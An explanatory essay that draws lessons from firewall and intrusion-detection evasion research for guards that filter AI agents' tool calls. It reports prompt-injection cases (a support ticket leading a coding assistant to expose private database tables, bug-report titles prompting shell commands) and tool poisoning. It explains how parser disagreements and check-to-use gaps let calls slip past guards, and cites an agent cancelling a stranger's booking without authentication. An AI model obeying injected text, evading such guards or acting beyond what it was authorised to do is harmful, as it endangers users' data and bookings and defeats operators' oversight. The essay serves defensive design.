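# What firewall and intrusion detection evasion teaches about filtering the tool calls of AI agents

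## How network filters and tool-call filters work

In computer security, a filter is a program that reads a message or a proposed action and then allows, blocks or reports it. The most familiar filters protect computer networks by reading traffic on its way to a machine and stopping what the network's owner does not want. A newer kind reads the actions of AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them search a database, run a command or cancel a booking. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. A filter can read such a request before another program carries it out.

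Both kinds of filter share a weakness. The filter and the recipient are separate programs, so the filter has to predict what the recipient will do with a message. Since the 1990s, attackers have got past network filters by sending traffic that the filter and the recipient interpret differently.

### What network filters read

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and handling information, and a payload, which holds the content. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a packet filter reads the header for the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the direction of travel and sometimes the port number, which identifies a service on the receiving machine. It does not examine the payload, so if a rule lets anyone reach the web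 server, a packet that carries an attack on that server also passes. Most firewalls also keep a table of open connections and pass a packet marked as part of a connection only if that connection is in the table.

A packet filter usually sits at the edge of a network, where all traffic must go through it. A web application firewall (WAF) sits directly in front of a website and reads HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. It can detect attacks that headers don't reveal, but it has to interpret each request much as the server will, which is hard to do fully. Scarfone and Hoffman report that organisations had largely given up a related device, the inbound proxy server, because it had to mimic the server behind it, which was nearly impossible for a server with many features.

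An intrusion detection system (IDS) inspects a copy of the traffic and raises alarms, but does not sit in the traffic's path. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes the usual design of the time. A network card picks up every passing packet, whatever its destination, and software searches the reassembled data for signatures, which are strings of characters known from earlier attacks. This design is convenient because installing the monitor disrupts nothing and the other machines don't have to be configured for it.

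The copied traffic doesn't show whether the receiving machine accepted each packet, so the monitor has to guess. Some operating systems discard packets with a faulty checksum (a number that lets the recipient detect damage), while others accept them. The receiving machine may also have run out of memory and dropped a packet that the monitor has already counted as delivered. Some monitors can respond to an alarm by closing the connection, but by then the first packets have arrived, and Ptacek and Newsham point out that an attacker can trick such a monitor into cutting off legitimate users.

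A filter in the path has more power because it can hold a message until it reaches a decision and can alter the message before passing it on. But it can still misread the message. A WAF that interprets a request differently from the web server can mistake an attack for a harmless request, just as an IDS can.

### Evasion

Evasion means making the filter's reading of a message differ from the recipient's, so that the filter passes something it was supposed to stop. Often the cause is a parser disagreement. A parser is the part of a program that turns raw bytes into structured data, and two parsers disagree when they derive different meanings from the same bytes. Evasion has three classic forms:

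- Fragmentation splits a message into pieces, so that a filter which examines the pieces singly, or joins them differently from the recipient, never has the message that the recipient ends up with.
- Encoding writes the same content in another notation, so that a filter searching for the plain characters finds no match, while the recipient decodes the content and acts on it.
- Protocol ambiguity exploits a message that the rules of the protocol, or the habits of programmers, allow two programs to interpret in two ways.

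All three have innocent uses or causes, so they are hard to forbid outright. One remedy is normalization, in which a program rewrites the input into one agreed form so that all later programs interpret it the same way.

### The path of a tool call

The software around a model, called its harness, assembles the model's context, checks its tool calls and runs them. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the result of each action becomes part of what the model reads on the next turn.

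*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents, including an airline agent that books, modifies and cancels flights. In its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), a written policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before updating the booking database. Suppose a customer asks such an agent to cancel reservation K4T9QX and confirms the details.

The cancellation function may be part of the same program as the agent, or it may run on another machine that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects agents to tool servers. The application that contains the agent, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page calls the host, creates one client for each server it talks to. The host keeps the full conversation and enforces security policy and consent, while a server receives only the information it needs. With its July 2026 release,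 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries.

With a tool server on another machine, the cancellation might travel like this:

1. The harness gives the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a definition of each tool. A definition contains a name, a description and a schema, which states what arguments the function takes and of what type.
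2. The model writes text that includes a call to `cancel_reservation` with the arguments `{"reservation_id": "K4T9QX"}`. The notation is JSON, a common text format for labelled values. The model itself runs nothing. Software at the model's provider separates the call from the surrounding text. **This is the first parse.**
3. The harness decodes the JSON text of the arguments into values that a program can use. **This is the second parse.** It then writes a new JSON message, an MCP request of the type `tools/call`, and sends it over HTTP.
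4. A gateway, a program on the route that directs requests to the right server and can refuse them, inspects the request. **If it reads the JSON body, this is the third parse.**
5. The guard, the component that decides whether the call may run, reads the arguments. **This is the fourth parse.** It may apply fixed rules, consult a second language model or ask a person. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.
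6. The executor, here the tool server, reads the arguments, validates them and carries out the cancellation. **This is the fifth parse.** It probably does so by sending a command to a database, which parses the reservation number once more.

Some agents have a shorter chain. When the harness, guard and executor are one program, they can share a single decoded copy of the arguments, which leaves much less room for disagreement. This works best when the arguments are plain data, such as a reservation number. But coding agents often pass a whole shell command as one string, which the shell (the program that runs typed commands) parses after the guard has checked it.

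The MCP specification addresses one disagreement of this kind. Since July 2026, a client that calls a tool over HTTP has had to copy the tool's name from the JSON body into an HTTP header, so that gateways and WAFs can route or refuse requests without parsing the body. A dishonest client could put a harmless tool's name in the header and a different one in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ. The original proposal from Model Context Protocol explains that components might otherwise "rely on different sources of truth".

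The server makes the comparison after the gateway has made its decision, so a gateway that reads only headers depends on a later check by another program. Older versions of the protocol do not require that check, and the proposal advises gateways that enforce policy on headers to refuse requests in those versions. The rule also does not help when the guard and the executor parse the same JSON body differently.

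The guard and the executor can also act on different data because they run at different times. The guard might look up K4T9QX and find a cheap ticket that the customer is allowed to cancel. If somebody changes the booking before the executor acts, the executor cancels a version of the booking that the guard never examined. The time between a check and the approved action is called the check-to-use gap.

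### Who can influence the call

The customer has the most direct influence, and may ask for something they have no right to. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a user asks an airline agent to cancel somebody else's reservation. An agent with a guard named DynaGuard cancelled it without authenticating the user. With AGENT-C, the guard that the paper proposes, the agent could neither look up nor cancel the reservation, and handed the conversation to a human. The call would have been harmful even if every program on the path had parsed it identically, because the harm depended on who was asking, which can't be determined from the reservation number.

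The model can also get a call wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. For example, it might pick the wrong booking when a customer has two. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends a strict mode, in which calls reliably follow the schema, instead of only on a "best effort" basis. But a schema only specifies a call's format, so a correctly formatted number for the wrong booking still satisfies it.

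An agent also reads outside content while it works, such as web pages, emails and files. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in this content to redirect the agent. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the outside content together as text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) cites a demonstration with Supabase, a database service. Researchers placed instructions in a support ticket, and a coding assistant that read the ticket could expose private tables through an MCP server with direct access to the database. Zhu and colleagues mention a similar case in which the titles of public bug reports on a software project led an agent to run shell commands.

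A tool server can influence the model through its tool descriptions, which the model reads before choosing a tool. The Coalition for Secure AI calls malicious changes to these descriptions "tool poisoning" and separately warns of altered schemas that add hidden parameters or harmful default values. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, clients should distrust a tool's annotations, which are statements about how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. Vetting each server separately is not enough, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog argued in March that the risk then belongs to the whole session. For example, a tool that reads private data may be safe alone but dangerous when combined with one that can send messages.

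The network attacker in Ptacek and Newsham's account forges the packets herself, but when an attacker plants text in a support ticket, the model writes the tool call and the harness then usually puts it into a fresh message. This probably makes tricks that depend on exact bytes harder, though less so for a user who can dictate an argument word for word. But the attacker may not need such tricks if she can get the model to make an ordinary call that does harm.

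### Lists, errors and failures

Once a filter has read a message, it checks it against an allowlist of what is permitted or a denylist of what is forbidden. An airline might allow its agent to call only the functions that look up, change and cancel bookings, or it might forbid only the function that issues refunds. If an attacker finds a new way of writing a forbidden request, a denylist lets it through by default, whereas an allowlist blocks it unless it resembles something permitted. Scarfone and Hoffman therefore recommend that firewalls generally block all traffic that the policy does not expressly permit. An allowlist can be less strict in coding agents, where Zhu and colleagues note that a command missing from the list may lead to a request for approval instead of a refusal.

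A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless action, such as a customer cancelling their own flight, and a false negative when it lets a harmful action through, such as DynaGuard's cancellation of a stranger's booking. The way an action is written can also cause false positives. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote JSON tool calls as shell commands that perform the same actions. On one set of test cases, this raised the false-positive rates of four out of five specialised guards by 21 to 47 percentage points.

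Finally, a filter may be unable to decide, or may stop working. It fails open if traffic then passes and fails closed if traffic then stops. A firewall that crashes and leaves the network connected has failed open, so an attacker who can crash it does not need to deceive it. An IDS always fails open, because traffic does not depend on it to pass. A tool-call guard might consult a second model that does not answer in time. The system fails open if the harness runs the cancellation anyway, and fails closed if the harness holds the call until a person has reviewed it, which makes the customer wait.

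Failing closed is safer, but it can block a lot of legitimate traffic. For example, some firewalls drop every fragmented packet because attackers have used fragments to hide attacks. Scarfone and Hoffman advise against this because the encrypted connections many organisations use for remote work often produce fragments.

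## The 1998 tests of intrusion detection systems with fragmented traffic

Fragments can hide an attack from a monitor that doesn't reassemble them exactly as the recipient does. In January 1998 Ptacek and Newsham, then at the company Secure Networks, tested whether four commercial products could reassemble fragments this way, and none could. Each product detected a well-known attack on web servers when it arrived in ordinary packets but missed it when it arrived in fragments. Ptacek and Newsham also argued that better programming would fix only some of these failures, a claim that can be checked against later tests.

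### How traffic is split and rejoined

The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets between machines. Some links on a route accept only small packets, so IP can split a large packet into fragments. Each fragment has an offset, which gives the position of its data in the original packet, and a flag that shows whether more fragments follow. Fragments may arrive in any order, so the recipient stores them until it has them all and then joins them by offset.

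TCP, the protocol that browsers and mail programs have long used to exchange data with servers, also splits data. It treats everything one side sends over a connection as a single stream of bytes and cuts it into segments, each with a sequence number that gives its place in the stream. The recipient uses these numbers to put the segments in order and acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender resends anything missing. Each segment travels inside an IP packet, which can itself be fragmented, so a sender can split the same message at both levels.

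A monitor that searches for an attack string has to do all of this too. Otherwise it misses a string split across pieces, much as a guard can miss a harmful action that an agent spreads over several tool calls.

Pieces can also overlap. A sender that gets no acknowledgement in time transmits the data again, so recipients routinely get the same bytes twice. This is harmless if the copies are identical. If they differ, the recipient has to choose which to keep. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specifications of TCP and of IPv4, the older version of IP, don't define which copy that should be. IPv6, the newer version, has banned overlapping fragments since 2009.

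Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at the word PLANE, and a sender transmits a five-byte message in two TCP segments. The first to arrive contains TE, for positions 4 and 5. The recipient has to store it because positions 1 to 3 are still empty. Then PLAN arrives, for positions 1 to 4, so position 4 could hold either T or N.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives first | | | | T | E |
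| Arrives second | P | L | A | N | |
| Result if the older byte wins | P | L | A | T | E |
| Result if the newer byte wins | P | L | A | N | E |

When Aubard and colleagues tested overlaps of this shape, Windows kept the older data, while Linux and FreeBSD (a free Unix-like system) took the newer. A monitor that follows the Windows rule therefore reads PLATE while a Linux server behind it receives PLANE, and no alarm goes off. The same thing happens with IP fragments, but in blocks of eight bytes, because their offsets are counted in those units. In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham had already found that Windows NT always kept the older data, while Linux, FreeBSD and several other systems preferred the newer data in some TCP overlaps.

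### Insertion and evasion

Ptacek and Newsham gave names to two kinds of mistake. In an insertion, the IDS accepts a packet that the recipient rejects. In an evasion, the IDS rejects a packet that the recipient accepts. (This is narrower than the general sense of the word.)

Either mistake can hide an attack. To get PLANE past the monitor, an attacker might send an extra X before the N, in a packet with a faulty checksum. The recipient discards the damaged packet and reads PLANE, but a monitor that doesn't verify checksums reads PLAXNE. In an evasion, the attacker would put the N in an unusual packet that the recipient accepts and the monitor ignores, so the monitor reads PLAE.

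An insertion attack works when the monitor accepts a packet that the recipient rejects, and an evasion attack works when the monitor rejects a packet that the recipient accepts. Adjusting the monitor's strictness to prevent one attack therefore tends to allow the other. The monitor is safe from both only if it accepts exactly the same packets as the machine it protects, but it usually protects many machines that differ in which packets they accept.

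The PLANE example doesn't quite fit either definition, because both machines accept both segments and end up with data that differs by a single byte. Aubard and colleagues noticed this gap and redefined the terms by outcome, so that an evasion puts the attack into the recipient's data but not the monitor's. An insertion does the reverse, which an attacker might use to set off false alarms or attack the monitor itself.

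### What the four products missed

Three of the four products were IDS products: RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, and SessionWall-3 from AbirNet. The fourth, NFR from Network Flight Recorder, was a programmable monitoring engine from which customers could build an IDS.

Ptacek and Newsham set up a quiet test network with a sending machine, the IDS and a target. The sender requested "phf", a web server script with a known security hole, because all four products had an alarm for it. As a control, the target, which ran FreeBSD 2.2, printed whatever text its TCP software delivered. The correct result was an alarm if the request reached the target intact and no alarm if the target discarded it. NetRanger came only with its own hardware, so they tested it over the internet at an organisation that owned one, and had to skip several tests.

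Two of the 27 tests checked whether each product could detect the undisguised request, and all four products passed both. The table shows how many of the other 25 each product failed, out of those that Ptacek and Newsham could run on it.

| Class of test | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent in IP fragments | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Order, repetition and numbering of TCP segments | 4 of 9 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
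| Opening and closing of connections | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Invalid packets that the target discards | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Data in the packet that opens a connection | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

"Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service: Eluding Network Intrusion Detection" warns against scoring products by counting test results, since one bug can make a product fail a whole class of tests. For example, the easiest fragmentation test sent the request in eight-byte fragments in the right order, and every product missed it. The harder tests, including the one with overlapping fragments, therefore don't show how the products would have resolved an overlap. NFR could rejoin fragments, but it did not search TCP streams that arrived in fragments.

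The paper's results for overlapping TCP segments are inconsistent. Its table shows all four products passing those tests, but its text describes SessionWall-3 and NFR as open to evasion because they reassembled overlapping segments differently from the target. The 1998 experiment is therefore weak evidence about overlaps, although the paper is often remembered for them. Its evidence about ordinary fragments is strong.

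A single out-of-order TCP segment was enough to defeat RealSecure, NetRanger and SessionWall-3, even though segments arrive out of order in normal traffic. Ptacek and Newsham suspected that the vendors had not tested their products thoroughly.

The last two rows of the table show the trade-off in how strictly a system checks packets. SessionWall-3 correctly ignored all three kinds of invalid packet, but it also ignored data in the packet that opens a connection, which the TCP specification requires recipients to accept. RealSecure and NFR detected the attack in the opening packet but accepted all three kinds of invalid packet.

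### What a monitor cannot learn from the traffic

Many of these failures were defects, because a packet contains everything a program needs to verify its checksum or put it in order. But Ptacek and Newsham also listed nine ambiguities that a monitor cannot resolve from the packets alone.

One ambiguity involves a counter in every IP packet. Each router on the way lowers the counter by one and drops the packet when it reaches zero. If more routers lie between the monitor and the recipient, an attacker can set the counter so that a packet passes the monitor but expires before it arrives. The packet is valid, and only a map of the network would show that it won't reach the recipient. Other ambiguities, such as overlaps, depend on the recipient's operating system or its settings.

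A monitor could wait for the recipient to acknowledge data before judging it. This would help against packets that never arrive, but the monitor still could not tell which of two conflicting segments the recipient kept. A TCP acknowledgement contains only the number of the next byte the recipient expects, so if an attacker sends two segments with the same sequence number and different contents, the acknowledgement is the same whichever one the recipient keeps.

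I think this is the part of the argument that holds in principle, but only for a monitor with no other source of information. Ptacek and Newsham said that a monitor that knew the network's layout and the recipients' settings and operating systems could potentially resolve each ambiguity on their list. Vendors later took up this suggestion. Cisco's *Target-Based Defragmentation Policies* explains that two hosts with different operating systems can rejoin the same overlapping fragments in entirely different ways. The remedy is for the monitor to apply the rules of the system the packet is addressed to.

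Even a complete list of operating systems isn't enough to predict how each server will handle fragments. In a discussion of a bug report, Tuexen (2025), in *IP reassembly issue in FreeBSD 14.1*, explained that FreeBSD handles the same sequence of fragments in the same way as long as it doesn't hit a limit. It needs limits on its queues and memory because an attacker could otherwise exhaust the machine with fragments. A separate machine can't easily tell whether a server is at its limit, because that depends on all the other traffic the server is handling at that moment.

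A device in the path of the traffic can avoid much of this guesswork by normalizing it. A passive monitor can't do this, but it can raise an alarm when the traffic is ambiguous, which Ptacek and Newsham recommended as better than nothing. A connection made up entirely of overlapping segments is almost certainly an attack, even if the monitor can't tell which one.

### Which failures vendors repaired

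Fourteen years later, Cheng, Lin and colleagues surveyed the field in *Evasion Techniques* (2012) and tested three newer systems: the open-source Snort and two commercial products, FortiGate and a system from ZyXEL, whose results they anonymised. They attacked a mail server through each system, using the tool Fragroute to disguise the traffic in 20 ways. A successful attack caused an email to arrive on the server, so they could confirm that the disguise had not broken the attack.

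All three systems withstood 18 of the 20 evasion techniques. They reassembled IP fragments, including overlapping ones, and correctly handled bad checksums, reordered packets and packets that expired on the way. Most of these techniques exploited defects found in the 1998 tests, which the vendors had since fixed.

The two disguises that still worked both cut the TCP stream into small segments, and one also made the segments overlap. Without overlaps, one commercial product missed the attack in segments of up to 91 bytes and the other in segments of up to 357. Snort failed only when the segments shrank to two bytes. Cheng and colleagues could read Snort's source code, so they added print commands to find out why. With three-byte segments, Snort rejoined 484 bytes before searching them and found all four strings its rule required. With two-byte segments, it rejoined only 269 bytes, and the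 last two strings were missing. All the necessary data had arrived, so the failure was due to a defect in Snort.

They also attributed the success of the overlapping segments to splitting. That explanation looks incomplete for Snort, which missed overlapping segments of up to 357 bytes, even though plain splitting had evaded it only with segments of two bytes or less.

Overlaps were the more persistent problem. In their 2025 tests, Aubard and colleagues sent all nine possible types of overlap between two pieces to current versions of Snort, Suricata and Zeek, three widely used open-source monitors. They compared the results with those of four families of operating systems, making 36 comparisons for each monitor and protocol. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the results differed.

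| Monitor | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 11% | 17% | 3% |
| Suricata | 22% | 25% | 3% |
| Zeek | 25% | 78% | 31% |

Zeek does worst because it applies one rule to every host and raises alarms about overlaps only if the operator switches them on. Snort and Suricata let the operator assign an operating system to each address, which has nearly solved the problem of two overlapping pieces for TCP. The only remaining mismatch was with Solaris.

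The same repair is out of date for IP fragments. The rules in Snort and Suricata come from operating system tests that other researchers published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle IPv4 fragments. These figures also assume that the operator has assigned the right operating system to every address, which is hard to do in a network with hundreds of machines and changing addresses.

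A follow-up paper, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests from two overlapping pieces to three, using a tool called PYROLYSE. Three pieces can be arranged in 409 ways. The paper tested 18 to 23 implementations of each protocol and found 15 distinct behaviours for IPv4 and 14 each for IPv6 and TCP. Snort and Suricata apply their two-piece rules to any number of pieces, which doesn't work reliably. In one set of TCP tests, Snort reassembled every pair the same way as Debian, a version of Linux, but reassembled 15 of the 409 triples differently.

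The cause is sometimes a feature unrelated to overlaps. Linux appears to merge neighbouring segments while they wait, to save memory. Suppose segments A and B are adjacent, and then a longer segment C arrives that begins where B begins. When two pieces start at the same point, Linux takes the newer data, so a monitor that applies this rule would replace B with C. But if Linux has already merged A and B, C begins in the middle of the merged block, so a different rule applies and Linux keeps the older data.

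Aubard and colleagues tried to predict the results for three pieces by adding such mechanisms to the rules for two pieces. They succeeded in only 25 of 61 cases, each one implementation of one protocol. They also found ordinary bugs. For some arrangements of the pieces, Snort and Suricata left a gap in the rejoined data, so a search for an attack string could fail even if the monitor had the right rule. Suricata's developers partly fixed this, but Snort's developers did not respond to the report.

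Both retests come from the same group, but *Lost in Reassembly*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports similar results. It ran 720 sequences of overlapping IPv6 fragments through several operating systems and through Suricata in a simulated 5G network, and found inconsistencies, particularly when fragments were retransmitted.

The disagreement over overlaps is partly a defect that vendors could keep fixing, provided they retest whenever an operating system changes. Aubard and colleagues no longer recommend relying on such fixes alone. They advise monitors to raise an alarm whenever more than two pieces overlap. Nobody knows how many false positives this would cause, because the last study the researchers could find of overlaps in real traffic dates from 2008. They also suggest that all operating systems adopt the same rule, which would gradually remove the ambiguity.

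### Overloading the monitor

Ptacek and Newsham's other general argument is that a passive monitor, which always fails open, is easier to overload than the machines it protects, because it must track the connections of all of those machines while each server handles only its own.

The attacker can choose traffic that takes little computation to send and a lot to process. Many programs of the time stored fragments in a simple ordered list and searched it from the start whenever a new fragment arrived. A flood of tiny fragments makes the list longer and every search slower. Once the monitor falls behind, the buffer of captured packets fills up, and the machine discards new packets before the monitor reads them. Fragments of packets that are never completed also use up memory.

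The monitor has to discard some data to keep working, which again lets its view of the traffic differ from the recipient's. If it discards the fragments of an incomplete packet sooner than the recipient does, an attacker can send the last fragment late, and the recipient will assemble a packet that the monitor has already dropped. TCP also lets a connection stay silent indefinitely, but no monitor can keep a record of every silent connection forever, so an attacker can wait until the monitor discards the record of hers.

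None of the 27 tests measured overload, so in 1998 this argument rested on reasoning alone. Later work supports it. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack on Snort 2.4.3 that needed only 4 kilobits per second of traffic, a tiny fraction of what even a slow network carries. It exploited Snort's pattern search, which went back and tried every possible combination of partial matches. The researchers who found the problem proposed storing intermediate results so that Snort would not repeat the work.

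Patterns that are slow to match are still a problem. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) tested Snort 2.9 with text crafted to slow its pattern matching. About 3,000 characters kept the matching software busy for 0.6 to 1.2 seconds per packet, when a packet inspector has only microseconds to spare. Snort limits the work it does on each match, but when it reaches the limit it skips the rule, so an attack that the rule should have caught can get through.

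No repair can stop a passive monitor from failing open, but in the 2026 test Snort sat in the path between the two machines and could have held the packet back. It failed open because its developers had decided that a rule that takes too long should count as not matching. Anyone who sets a time limit on a tool-call guard also has to decide whether a check that runs out of time should let the call through.

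## The 2001 traffic normalizer and its alternatives

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a device called a traffic normalizer. It sits in the path of all traffic entering an organisation's network and rewrites packets so that they can be interpreted in only one way. The IDS and the recipient both get the rewritten packets, so the IDS doesn't have to predict how the recipient will interpret ambiguous traffic. Unlike a firewall, a normalizer isn't meant to keep anyone out, although one machine can do both jobs. Another research group had the same idea at about the same time and called its device a protocol scrubber.

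The alternatives leave the traffic unchanged. The monitor can use information about how each recipient behaves, or a protocol's maintainers can forbid ambiguous messages.

### Three sources of ambiguity

Handley and colleagues identified three reasons why a monitor can misread traffic:

- The monitor implements the protocol incompletely. For example, it can't rejoin fragments, which was the most widespread failure in the 1998 tests.
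- Recipients behave differently, for example when fragments overlap.
- The monitor has no record of which packets reach the recipient.

Careful programming can fill the gaps in an incomplete monitor but, as Ptacek and Newsham had argued, it can't supply facts about the recipients and the network. An attacker may well know them, since she can send test packets to a server beforehand and watch how it responds.

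In the paper's main example, an attacker sends two versions of a four-letter text, one letter per TCP packet. The packets carrying "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix systems, have hop counters high enough to reach the server. The packets carrying "nice" have lower counters and expire on the way. The server receives only "root", but a monitor closer to the attacker picks up two letters for each position.

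The monitor could follow every possible reading separately, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis. This works when there are few readings. For example, some systems erase the last typed character when they receive a backspace and others when they receive a delete, so the monitor has to follow only two readings for a whole login. But two candidate letters in each of four positions make 2⁴ = 16 possible texts, and twenty such positions make more than a million.

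Ptacek and Newsham had recommended raising an alarm when traffic is ambiguous. Handley and colleagues noted that such an alarm warns of a possible attack but can't identify it. They also noted that it would cause false positives, because real networks carry a fair amount of odd but harmless traffic, including conflicting retransmissions and overlapping fragments.

### How the normalizer rewrites traffic

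The normalizer stores a packet's fragments until it has them all. It then joins them, resolves any overlap by its own rule and forwards the complete packet. If the packet is too large for the internal network, the normalizer splits it again into fragments that don't overlap.

The server never gets the original fragments, so it doesn't matter how it would have resolved the overlap. If the pieces could form either PLATE or PLANE, the normalizer picks one, and the server and the monitor both read that word. If it is PLATE, the attack fails, and if it is PLANE, the monitor raises the alarm. The two ends of the connection lose nothing, since the rules of IP allow routers to reassemble packets, though they normally don't. The main drawback is that the normalizer needs memory to hold the waiting fragments.

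The hop counter, which IP calls the time to live (TTL), is harder to normalize without side effects. A monitor could measure the distance to every server and ignore packets that will expire on the way, but routes change, and an attacker might be able to trigger a change. The monitor could also wait for the error messages routers send when packets expire, but routers limit how many they send.

The normalizer instead raises every low counter to a fixed minimum, which the operator sets higher than the longest path inside the network. No packet that passes the monitor can then expire before it arrives. This has three costs:

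- It breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that finds the route to a machine by sending packets that expire one router further along each time.
- Some programs look for a nearby service by sending a message to a group of machines with a low counter and raising the counter until one answers. Behind a normalizer, all the machines in the group seem equally close.
- If a misconfigured route leads back through the normalizer, packets can circulate forever and use up the network's capacity.

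For conflicting retransmissions, the normalizer keeps a copy of all TCP data that the recipient hasn't yet acknowledged. When a later packet covers the same positions with different content, the normalizer overwrites that content with its stored copy. In the example with "root" and "nice", the letters arrive as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives first | n | o | c | t |
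| Arrives second | r | i | o | e |
| Normalizer forwards both times | n | o | c | t |

The monitor and the server both read "noct", which is neither of the attacker's texts. Both packets for a position now contain the same letter, so it no longer matters which one expires on the way. An honest sender is unaffected, because a retransmission is supposed to repeat the original bytes. However, the normalizer has to store data for every open connection.

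### A search through the packet headers

Handley and colleagues went through each protocol's header field by field to find as many ambiguities as possible, not just the known ones. For each field, they considered its possible values, what those values mean, how an attacker could exploit them, what a normalizer could do in response, and what harm that response would cause to legitimate traffic.

One field is a flag that forbids routers to fragment a packet. An attacker can set it on a packet too large for some link inside the network, so that the monitor reads the packet but the router at that link drops it. The normalizer prevents this by clearing the flag. However, honest senders use the same flag to find the largest packet a route can carry, so clearing it disables that search and can slow their connections.

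Another field is a single bit that the IP specification reserves and requires to be zero. If an attacker sets it, some machines may discard the packet and others may not. The normalizer clears the bit rather than dropping the packet as invalid. If somebody later finds a use for the bit, connections that use it will lose the new feature but still work.

The normalizer also fills unused padding with zeros, although Handley and colleagues could think of no attack that uses the padding. They expected to overlook some attacks but hoped to stop them anyway, because they had "normalized away the degrees of freedom to express the attack".

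The search produced 73 normalizations, of which 38 were for TCP, 24 for IP, 9 for ICMP (the protocol for error and test messages) and 2 for UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP. The accompanying program, norm, implemented 54 of them. Most are optional, so each site can decide which side effects it will accept.

The search also turned up an ambiguity that no normalizer can remove. TCP lets a sender mark a byte as urgent. If the sender transmits "robot" and marks the "b", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting inside that program. Both readings are legitimate, so the normalizer has no correct way to rewrite the packet. In practice the monitor can follow both readings, because the protocols Handley and colleagues knew of keep the same setting for a whole connection.

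### What the tests of norm measured

To check each normalization, Handley and colleagues edited recorded traffic to include the relevant anomaly, ran it through norm and inspected the result. They then ran the output through norm again to make sure a second pass changed nothing.

They measured speed on a 1.1 GHz PC that cost less than 1,000 dollars. The main test used 100,000 packets recorded at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 88% of them TCP.

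| Test | Packets per second |
|---|---|
| Copying the packets without examining them | 727,270 |
| Normalizing them after replacing every TCP header with a UDP header | 378,000 |
| Normalizing the original packets | 101,000 |
| Normalizing them with every TCP packet duplicated | 60,220 |

TCP takes the most processing because norm has to keep a record of each connection. Norm processed 101,000 packets per second, or 397 megabits per second. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a link like their own site's, which carried 100 megabits per second in each direction. This is an estimate, because norm read the packets from memory and wrote them back, so the test left out the work of receiving and sending them. To support the estimate, they cited an existing software router that forwarded 333,000 small packets per second on a slower PC.

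Fragments could slow norm much more. Handley and colleagues cut the recorded packets into about 3 million fragments and shuffled them. With light shuffling, norm took in almost 300,000 fragments per second. Shuffling over stretches of 2,000 fragments reduced the rate to about 145,000, because norm had to keep up to 335 incomplete packets in memory at once.

In the main test, norm made 112,308 changes to the 100,000 packets of ordinary traffic. Nearly all were simple changes to IP headers, such as raising the TTL or clearing the flag that forbids fragmentation, and only 757 concerned TCP. A normalizer therefore alters a lot of harmless traffic to be sure of catching the rare packet crafted by an attacker. The paper presents strong evidence of the overhead but relies on reasoning to support the benefit. It doesn't report how many connections the changes harmed or how many more attacks an IDS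 detected behind norm.

### Memory, attacks and restarts

Like a monitor, a normalizer has to remember fragments and the state of each connection, so an attacker can try to fill its memory. Overloading its processor helps her less, because a slow normalizer delays traffic but doesn't let ambiguous packets through.

A fixed memory limit is enough for fragments. When the limit is reached, the normalizer discards the oldest fragments, which is tolerable because IP never guarantees delivery. For connections, norm monitors its own memory use. If it appears to be under attack, it creates a record only after a machine inside the network has sent a packet on that connection, so a flood of requests to nonexistent machines takes up no memory.

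When memory runs low, the normalizer can fail closed by cutting connections that aren't making progress. But this may let an attacker who can't get an attack past the monitor make the normalizer cut off legitimate users instead.

The normalizer also needs a rule for when to delete its record of a connection. A TCP reset message ends a connection at once, but the network may lose the reset or the recipient may reject it. If the normalizer deletes its record too early, an attacker can keep using a connection that the normalizer no longer tracks. If it never deletes records after a reset, its memory slowly fills up.

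Handley and colleagues solved this by having the normalizer send the recipient a keep-alive after forwarding a reset. A keep-alive is a packet that contains no new data but requires an answer. The normalizer deletes the record only if the recipient answers with a reset of its own, which shows that it has closed the connection. If the connection is still open, the recipient answers with an ordinary acknowledgement.

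A similar trick lets norm handle connections that were already open when it started. The protocol scrubber accepted only connections that opened while it was running, so a restart cut off every existing connection. Restarts are common, since operators change settings and programs run out of memory, and a patient attacker can keep a connection open until one happens. When norm receives an outside packet for a connection it has no record of, it removes the data and forwards the rest as a keep-alive. If the connection is real, the machine inside the network acknowledges the packet, and norm creates a record. The sender gets no acknowledgement for the missing data, so it sends the data again.

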